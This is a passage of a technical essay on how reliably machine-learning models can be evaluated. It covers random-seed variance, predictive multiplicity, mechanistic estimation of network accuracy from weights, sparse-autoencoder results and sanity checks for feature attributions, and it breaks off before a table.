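*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size scored consistently on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs at the largest size in which the training loss had suddenly jumped. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of 300-million-weight models trained from different random seeds, which is very small for a language model.

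The contrast is sharper in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with a 2-billion-weight language component six times, with different random seeds, on 460 hours of clean read speech. The word error rate on similar held-out speech differed by at most 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out speech had the highest. The seed also changed how errors were distributed across groups of speakers. On another collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, spanned 4.68 points across the six runs, whereas the usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

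The spread on Common Voice fell to 2.66 points with an 8-billion-weight version. Part of that fall is expected, because Ginjala and colleagues trained the larger version only three times, and three runs usually cover a narrower range than six. Using a larger and more varied set of training data also reduced the seed's effect. At 460 hours, changing the seed affected measures of fairness more than a major design choice did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but at 960 hours it did so in only 6.

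A model tends to learn some skills either almost fully or hardly at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 versions of a language model with half a billion weights, each with its last attention layer and output layer reset at random. They trained each version further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near 0% on such questions because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others learned the format and scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the researchers repeated this with a model three times the size, all 80 versions learned the format. Versions of the larger model split into the same two groups only when the mix contained fewer questions. In this experiment, the random seed mattered most when a model had barely enough capacity or data to learn the skill.

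Further training on ordinary data can make a language model less safe, by an amount that depends partly on the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five small Llama models given identical further training. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error normally quoted for a benchmark of that size. If an operator reads that one version of a model beat another by four points, the seed alone may explain the difference.

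The best evidence on whether scale removes these differences comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They compared groups of similar models, many of them identical except for the seed, and measured how much the models disagreed about the next piece of text. Disagreement shrank with the number of weights, N, roughly as

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20

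A model ten times as large has 17% to 37% less disagreement. Halving the disagreement requires a model about 32 times as large at the fastest rate in that range, and thousands of times as large at the slowest. The errors common to all the models in a group fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the remaining error. Disagreement was higher on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

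So scale reduces the variation, but slowly. These measurements concern predictions of text, and it's less clear how they relate to the kind of failure that stress tests reveal. Direct evidence on the largest models is also scarce, because training one from many seeds costs too much. Van der Wal and colleagues review earlier work that used several seeds, and the largest models they mention have 7 billion weights.

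### Disagreement on individual cases

Two models can have the same accuracy and still give many people different predictions. Suppose two models each make a yes-or-no prediction for the same 1,000 patients, and each is wrong about 100, so both are 90% accurate. If they are wrong about the same 100 patients, all their predictions match. If they have no errors in common, their predictions differ for 200 patients.

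Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same case. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several ways to measure it. One is the share of pairs of models that disagree about a given case. If seven of ten models flag a patient and three do not, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%. Another is the range between the lowest and highest probabilities the models give.

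Pairs of McCoy's BERT copies gave different answers to about 7% of the held-out examples. The models in *PolyPythias* had similar average scores but disagreed more on individual answers. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In D'Amour's image experiments, pairs of standard networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs and 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. Pairs of larger networks pretrained on far more data disagreed on 6% and 25%, respectively.

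*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that in medicine, the random seed ultimately determines what a single model predicts for some patients. A doctor can't identify these patients from a description of the algorithm or from the model's overall accuracy. A hospital could identify them by training several models, then have a person review the cases where they disagree. But models can also agree on a wrong answer. All 100 of McCoy's copies matched the official label on 6,526 of 9,815 held-out examples, but all 100 were wrong on another 526.

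Developers can also try to remove the disagreement between the models. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose correcting training labels that no good model can predict, using extra labelled cases to fix local biases, and adjusting pairs of models where they conflict. They then train one readable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions.

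### The Rashomon effect

The "Rashomon set" in that title is the set of models that fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. He writes out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and the variable with the largest weight in the first is missing from the other two. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

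People draw two lessons from this, and the hopeful one is that if many good models exist, some of them are probably readable. Rudin (2025) explains why in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. When outcomes are noisy, many different functions fit the data about equally well. A complicated function that fits well usually has a smoother one close to it that fits nearly as well, so a large enough set of good models tends to include simple ones.

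Breiman thought that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Rudin replies that his trees came from a method that did not search for the best tree, and that modern computers can find accurate small trees within minutes. She limits her claim mainly to noisy problems such as predicting crime or illness, and accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. Breiman's results fit this division fairly well. On diabetes records, a forest had an error rate of 24.2% and a single tree 25.3%. On images of letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, the forest's error rate was 3.4% and the tree's was 12.4%.

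Reading one good model may reveal little about the others. This is consistent with Rudin's argument, because a hospital that installs a readable model and keeps it can read the model it uses. But what staff learn from reading it may no longer apply after the supplier retrains it. Breiman found that removing 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Staff who had learned which inputs the old tree used would have to start again, and they couldn't tell from an unchanged accuracy figure that the tree was different.

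However, models trained from different seeds also have much in common. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their language models stored information about grammar and meaning in similar ways whatever the seed. How much we can learn about one model from another seems to depend on how far the cases are from the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets. All of them were almost perfect on familiar strings, but different models followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

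## Estimating performance from a trained network's weights and internal activity

A trained network's weights determine its output for every possible input, including the unfamiliar bracket strings on which Li's transformers differed. So someone with the weights could, in principle, deduce how well the network performs without running it. An estimate made this way is called a mechanistic estimate.

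*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives an example of how this differs from testing. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a crude look at its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible input combinations and gets 1 every time. A tester would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. A purely deductive method would change the estimate only for the 100 combinations checked and keep it at 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001. A better estimate would require finding a reason in the weights why the output should be 1.

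Testing is clearly better here, but deduction has the advantage when the event is very rare. If a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

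The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to read the explanations behind such estimates. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. An operator would then know something about the model's performance without understanding the model.

### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its simplest member has ten weights and reads two numbers in sequence, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. It makes about one mistake in 13,000.

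A version that the researchers built by hand makes the method easy to see. The network holds two values between steps:

After reading a: h₁ = max(a, 0) and h₂ = max(−a, 0)

After reading b: g₁ = max(−h₁ + h₂ + b, 0) and g₂ = max(h₁ − h₂ − b, 0)

Score for a = g₁ − g₂, score for b = g₂ − g₁

h₁ − h₂ equals a, whatever the sign of a. So g₁ is max(b − a, 0), g₂ is max(a − b, 0), and the score for a is b − a. The network picks the number with the higher score. Given 3 and then 5, it scores the 3 at 2 and the 5 at −2, so it correctly picks the 3. It is right for every pair of unequal numbers.

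The trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. After some rescaling that leaves its outputs unchanged, its second step is

g₁ = max(−p·h₁ + q·h₂ + b, 0) and g₂ = max(r·h₁ − s·h₂ − b, 0)

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The score for b minus the score for a is then v·g₂ − u·g₁, where u and v are positive numbers that come from the output weights.

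Take the case where a is positive, so that h₁ = a and h₂ = 0. There are three possibilities:

- If b is below p·a, only g₂ is above zero, and the network picks b. This is right, because p is at most 1 and b must be smaller than a.
- If b is above r·a, only g₁ is above zero, and the network picks a. This is also right, because r is at least 1.
- If b is in between, both are above zero, and the difference in scores is (u·p + v·r)·a − (u + v)·b.

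In the third case, the network would make no errors if the two coefficients, u·p + v·r and u + v, were equal. Training brought them to within about 1 part in 2,048 of each other, so the network goes wrong only when a and b are almost equal. Negative values of a give three more cases, which work in the same way.

To turn this into an error rate, we need to know which pairs the network will meet. The researchers draw a and b independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). If each pair is a point on a page, with a across and b up, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal line a = b, one for positive numbers and one for negative. A line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 radians with the diagonal, so the two wedges together take up 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle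 is 2π radians, which gives

error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate measured by running the network. The deduction took a few arithmetic operations instead of the tens of thousands of runs that sampling would have needed. A held-out test of 1,000 pairs would find no mistakes about 93% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center also tries to measure whether an explanation is complete. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation relies on counts as one bit of surprise. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four easy cases for 4, and the near-equality in the two difficult cases for about 22. The researchers consider a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits training had to put into the weights, and they think the total here, about 40, is plausibly about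 right.

Even this complete explanation gives an error rate only for a stated population. Suppose someone used the network to compare pairs of sensor readings that always agree to within 1 part in 5,000. All pairs of a given sign would fall on the same side of the network's slightly tilted boundary, so the network would always pick the same position for them. If each reading were equally likely to be the smaller, the network would be wrong half the time. Someone with the weights could predict this failure, but only after learning what the readings would be like.

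### From 32 weights to 432

The next network in the family has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Going through its cases one by one would take too many separate checks to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between its neurons to treat many cases together. They could then deduce its accuracy with about as much computation as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the first. They also used what they had learned to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

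A network with 432 weights and 16 neurons finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognizable functions rather than analyze every case. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others depend on the largest number when a different recent entry is excluded. These values help identify the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, excluding the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while excluding the 3 or the 7 leaves it at 9, so 9 is the largest and 7 the second-largest. The researchers built a 22-neuron network that uses this method and is right 99% of the time.

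But their analysis covered only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that make them hard to analyze in the same way. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and are less accurate for the more complex neurons. The researchers can therefore partly explain how the network works, but they can't deduce its 95.3% accuracy from its weights with as little computation as sampling needs. Running the network on just 1,000 random lists would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

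The Alignment Research Center has made estimating performance from weights and internal activity an open challenge, and would regard success on most of the larger of its small networks as a major breakthrough. Since a single estimate can be close by luck, it suggests adding random noise to the weights and checking the method on many altered versions of the network. Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so a full explanation of a language model would presumably have to cover some mechanism for doing this.

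### Proofs of accuracy

An estimate of a network's accuracy can be wrong by an unknown amount. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove that accuracy is at least a certain figure. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers compared this exhaustive check with shorter proofs based on how the networks work.

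| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (try every input) | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

All three rows describe the same networks, whose true average accuracy is 99.92%. The lower figures are less informative but still true, since a network that is right 99.92% of the time is right at least 70.2% of the time.

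The networks use attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a sequence contributes to a transformer's output. Larger numbers receive more attention, and the network copies the number that receives the most. The cubic proof, whose number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses this structure to avoid trying every sequence. It finds the hardest sequences for each combination of a few relevant numbers, and if the network gets those right, it must get the easier ones right too. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

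The sub-cubic proof saves another factor of 16 by not calculating all of the network's attention scores. It describes them with a simple pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, plus a residue that the pattern doesn't explain. This residue weakens the guarantee. For example, the largest number might lead its nearest rival by 0.8 points of attention, with a residue of ten small terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Terms like these mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3, so the network nearly always gets the answer right. But a proof can't rely on the terms cancelling without showing why they do. It must cover the case where all ten point the wrong way, which would add up to 1.0 and reverse the result, so it can't count the answer as correct.

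The guarantee weakens further when the unexplained part of the network's behavior passes through several calculations, because the proof has to allow for the worst case at each one. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of patternless errors as a key obstacle to short proofs. They also found that proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. In this setting, understanding a network better tells us more about its accuracy. But a researcher could explain most of what a network does and still get only a weak guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the unexplained part.

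### Random networks

The sub-cubic proof has to allow for the worst case in its residue, while mechanistic estimates can treat unexplained terms as random noise that mostly cancels out. This works best on a network that really is random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports such a result. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its own weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The researchers estimated the average output of MLPs whose weights are random numbers, as they are before training.

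A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it has two inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and weights of 3 and 4. Its total then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of a normal variable after replacing negative values with zero is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so

average output = 5 / √(2π) ≈ 2.0

This calculation doesn't require running the neuron. It is harder for later layers, because their inputs are no longer normally distributed and are correlated with each other. The researchers' algorithm therefore carries a summary of the values from layer to layer. The summary contains their averages, variances and correlations, along with some higher-order cumulants, which describe how three or more neurons vary together. A longer summary gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation.

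For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of this algorithm beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage was even larger for rare outputs. Sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in the number of samples, but with similar computation the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that to within 30%. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm must beat sampling once the network is wide enough. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimized it for the hardware.

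The method depends on the weights being random, but a network with random weights doesn't do anything useful. In a wide random network, the values in each layer stay close to a normal distribution, so a summary with only the simpler statistics loses little. Training can create relationships that such a summary misses. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, independently of each other, and the network learns to activate a third when exactly one of them is active. Any two of the three then look unrelated, but together they determine the third. An estimate based on correlations between pairs would treat all three as independent, and could be badly wrong if the output depended on their combination.

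To handle trained networks, the researchers want to give their algorithm "advice" about which complicated relationships to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to collect this advice during training by detecting each piece of structure as the network acquires it. The researchers compare random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and each training step to the inductive step, which they expect to be much harder. In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it had not solved even that case.

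Access to a trained network's weights can also help estimate how often it will produce rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of doing this for particular unlikely words in small language models. The best method used the weights to search for inputs that lead to the rare word, sampled more heavily around them, and then corrected for the extra sampling. This method and another that extrapolated from the model's internal values both outperformed ordinary sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this line of research, also concludes that methods with access to the model's internals outperform naive sampling.

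All these methods need a mathematical description of the inputs, and they estimate something a computer can calculate. The researchers extended their work on random networks from average outputs to a measure of error, but that error was how much one network's outputs differed from another's. A hospital with such an estimate for its readmission model would still have to count how many flagged patients return.

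### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center turned its estimation problem into a public contest. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average value of each final neuron within a fixed budget of arithmetic. The rules published by AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, allowed any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the centre said that its existing methods break down as networks get deeper, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

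The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

The most detailed account is by an entrant, a security engineer who writes as jamesrahenry and whose formula-based method finished 133rd of 311 on the public leaderboard. One team tested the limits of such formulas by replacing the approximations in a standard one with exact values. This version, which nobody could have entered, would still have placed only about fifth, so careless programming does not fully explain the formulas' poor results.

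The successful samplers did use the weights. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, compiled the entrants' published methods with help from a language model. Many entrants worked out which neurons would almost never be active and skipped the arithmetic for them. Several also replaced random inputs with a set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly around a sphere. On one team's test networks, ordinary random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of an evenly spread set. The same team used a formula to estimate the values at the ninth layer, then used the difference between these estimates and its samples to correct its final answer. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The team's best estimator without sampling improved greatly on earlier formulas, but its squared error was still about eight times that of careful sampling.

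Formulas seem to have lost to sampling mainly because of depth, since each layer adds to the error in the summary. jamesrahenry compared a basic formula with basic sampling on networks of many shapes. Sampling overtook the formula at about 24 layers when the network was 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers when it was 1,024 wide. At the contest's network shape, the two were almost equal, so the leading entries won by improving on basic sampling.

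For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make the centre's kind of formula more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The first phase shows that running a network on sampled inputs can take less computation than using a formula to estimate its average output, even when every weight is available and the network is untrained. It doesn't show that sampling is always better, because formulas had already won on wide, shallow networks.

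### A stronger conjecture fails

The centre bases this research on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that for any network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided the method receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's description. The method must also handle a range of related questions about the network, so that the advice cannot simply contain the answer. The principle is not fully formal, because the centre has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

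The researchers hoped to get around this gap by proving that some method always does strictly better than sampling, if only slightly. They could then have looked for methods with this precisely defined property instead of arguing about what counts as mechanistic. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that this stronger conjecture is very likely false in general. The researchers had found methods with this advantage for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

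The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly reduces their confidence in it. But it does limit what anyone should expect from access to the weights. Deduction probably has no general advantage over sampling that applies to every computation. It may still beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, but only because of their particular structure.

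### Forecasting from internal activity

A more modest use of a network's internals is to look for warning signs. Researchers run the network, record the values inside it, and check whether those values predict how it will behave on other inputs. They need to find a pattern that correlates with success or failure, but they don't need a complete explanation of the network.

Li and colleagues looked for such patterns in their 270 transformers. Each had learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fitted two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly, as in "(())", so the string "))((" satisfies only the first rule. The training data contained no strings of this kind, so a held-out test from the same source couldn't show which rule a model had learned.

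The models' attention patterns on familiar strings were a good indication of which models would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Models whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets were likely to do so. Looking inside the models succeeded here, because the patterns helped distinguish models with the same near-perfect score before any of them had been tested on a difficult string.

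The researchers then removed the patterns to test whether the models depended on them. In some models, removing the pattern made the model follow the nesting rule more closely. So the pattern predicted whether a model would follow the rule, even where the model didn't use the pattern to do so. Someone who mistook the pattern for the mechanism would have made a correct forecast for the wrong reason. But a researcher who rejected every pattern that failed the removal test would have discarded a useful predictor.

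This kind of forecast depends on having many similar models to compare. Li and colleagues knew which two rules to look for and had test strings that distinguished them, so they could check which attention patterns went with which rule. A hospital with one readmission model has no similar models to compare it with, and may not know what other rules the model could have learned.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers were correct, which is closer to what an operator needs. Their study, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, covers manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. It relies on causal features, internal values that predictably change the answer when researchers alter them.

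Suppose a model has to say whether a price of $5.40 is between $3 and $8. If researchers have established that it separately represents whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, those two representations are causal features. Huang and colleagues used such features to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and tested two methods. The first transferred the features' values from the case in question into the model's processing of other prompts and checked whether the output changed as expected from the mechanism. If it didn't, the model had probably not followed that mechanism, and its answer was more likely to be wrong. The second predicted correctness directly from the features' values.

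Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of prompts. Under distribution shift, the causal features gave an average AUC 13.84% higher than earlier methods, which use signals such as the model's confidence or internal values chosen without regard to their causal role. This is some of the best evidence that understanding a mechanism helps people predict errors in new conditions. It also fits the idea that features that produce the answer are more likely to remain informative in new conditions than features that merely accompany correct answers in familiar cases.

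But the method needs examples that people have marked as correct or incorrect, and a mechanism that researchers have already identified. That may be worth the effort for a narrow, repeated task, but open-ended medical questions may have no known mechanism to check. An operator could use the method's ranking to choose which answers a person should review first, but would still need labelled cases from the new conditions to learn what share of answers are wrong.

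### Dictionaries of features

Researchers can't find causal features by hand for every task, so many have tried to produce a general list of what a model represents. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of features and describes the first network's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. People or language models then look at the text that activates each feature and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "requests for help with a weapon". If the labels were reliable, an operator could read in plain words what the model was responding to.

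In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. A simple classifier trained on the raw activity was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Classifiers restricted to a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data well. Those using about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

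In this test, the classifier that used the raw activity was more dependable under distribution shift, even though that activity is a long list of numbers that a person cannot interpret. One possible reason is that the dictionary leaves out part of the activity, and the missing part matters more for unusual prompts. Another is that an entry may respond to something narrower than its label suggests. For example, an entry labeled "requests about weapons" may respond only to the usual wording of those requests. If the label was based on familiar examples, it will seem correct until someone words a request differently.

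Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using more than 100 datasets. They tested conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful features might help, including scarce data, wrong labels and distribution shift. Dictionary-based classifiers had no consistent advantage over good simple methods in any of these conditions. The dictionaries helped the researchers notice some problems in the data, such as incorrect labels, but the researchers could also find these problems with simpler classifiers. Classifiers based on a better dictionary might perform better.

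## Tests of methods that show which inputs a model used

Most operators never see a network's internal activity. A supplier is more likely to show them a feature attribution, which is usually a bar chart with a score for each input if the data is a table of patient records, and a heat map laid over the picture if it is an image. Researchers test these methods on models whose reliance on certain inputs they already know, so they can check whether the explanation is correct.

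### How the methods calculate their scores

LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, only require running the model, not access to its weights. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes both as ways to approximate a complicated model near one case with a simple linear formula. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each input's score is its coefficient in the formula.

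SHAP treats inputs as unknown by replacing them with typical values, then restores the real values one at a time and measures how the output changes. The change from restoring an input can depend on the order, so the input's score is the average change over all possible orders. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the average from a sample.

Computing a gradient saliency map requires the model's weights. For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the score for a class such as "horse" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One variant, integrated gradients, adds up these rates along a path from a blank image to the real one.

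SHAP is easy to work through on a model with two inputs:

f = 0.5a + 0.3b

Suppose a averages 1 and b averages 2, and we want to explain a case where a = 2 and b = 4.

Output for the average case: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1

Output for this case: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2

Raising a from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and raising b from 2 to 4 adds 0.6. The order of the changes makes no difference here, so the attributions are 0.5 for a and 0.6 for b. They sum to 1.1, the difference between the two outputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

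The order does matter if the model multiplies its inputs. With f = a × b and the same numbers, the output rises from 2 to 8. Raising a first adds 2, and raising b then adds 4. In the other order, b adds 2 and a adds 4. SHAP gives each input the average, 3.

For the linear model, a gradient method would give 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, ranking a first, whereas SHAP ranks b first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in each input, while SHAP also accounts for how far this case is from the average. An operator who sees only the words "most important factor" can't tell which of these the software measured.

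### The missing outcome

None of these calculations uses the true outcome, y. Suppose two hospitals each send 100 patients home, and the patients at one have the same recorded inputs as the patients at the other. The model flags the same 40 at both, and 35 patients return to each hospital. At the first hospital, 30 of the patients who returned were flagged, so the model is right about 85 of the 100. At the second, only 10 were flagged, so it is right about 45.

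SHAP and gradient methods would give every patient the same scores at both hospitals, as would LIME, apart from some random noise. The explanations could be perfectly faithful at both because they describe what the model does with its inputs, which is the same in both places.

An attribution can still help someone judge a model's performance if they also know, for example, that a highlighted input has no real connection with the outcome.

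### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a serious flaw this way. They compared two image classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, a neural network and a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were very accurate on held-out photographs, including those of horses.

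The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward through a model and divides its output among the pixels. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed that it appeared mainly on pictures of horses.

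When the researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's "horse" score dropped substantially, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

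The discovery depended on people who knew that a tag isn't part of a horse and wouldn't accompany horses elsewhere. The edits were just as important, because they directly tested whether the tag changed the classifier's answer. The classifier also relied on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. It's harder to judge whether that was a mistake, because hurdles are a reasonable clue in pictures from a showjumping event but not in pictures of a field. Doctors also needed medical knowledge to see what was wrong with the pneumonia risk model.

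Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a cue that they had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They wrote software that sorts the heat maps for a whole dataset into groups, so that a person can look at a few typical maps instead of thousands. With it, they found that the neural network recognized some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture. The developers had added padding to make every picture square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

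The heat maps revealed both flaws, which an ordinary held-out test had missed, but they didn't show how often either classifier would fail. Most horse pictures had no tag, and someone would have to count the older classifier's errors on those to learn how well it recognized horses.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and making new heat maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a lot.

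Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomized. With integrated gradients, many pixels switched between positive and negative, but a person could still make out the bird in the map.

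In another check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, so they could do no better than guess in a test. For a new picture of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced maps that traced much of the digit. Someone looking at these maps could easily conclude that the network had recognized the zero.

The likely reason is that some methods mostly pick out edges. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, which is not trained and does not depend on any classifier, and its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. People expect an explanation to outline the object, so they tend to accept one that does.

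Later work supports the division between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, give different results when the weights are randomized. Researchers still use the check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to heat maps from a newer type of image classifier. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map may still misrepresent which parts of the picture mattered.

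### Retesting the tag with watermarks

The heat map in the horse study highlighted a tag that the classifier used. The study didn't establish whether the map would also have highlighted a tag that the classifier ignored. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs (*Feature salience*, 2026).

The researchers made three versions of the collection. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to tell dogs from cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, varying the random seed and the division of the data, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUC.

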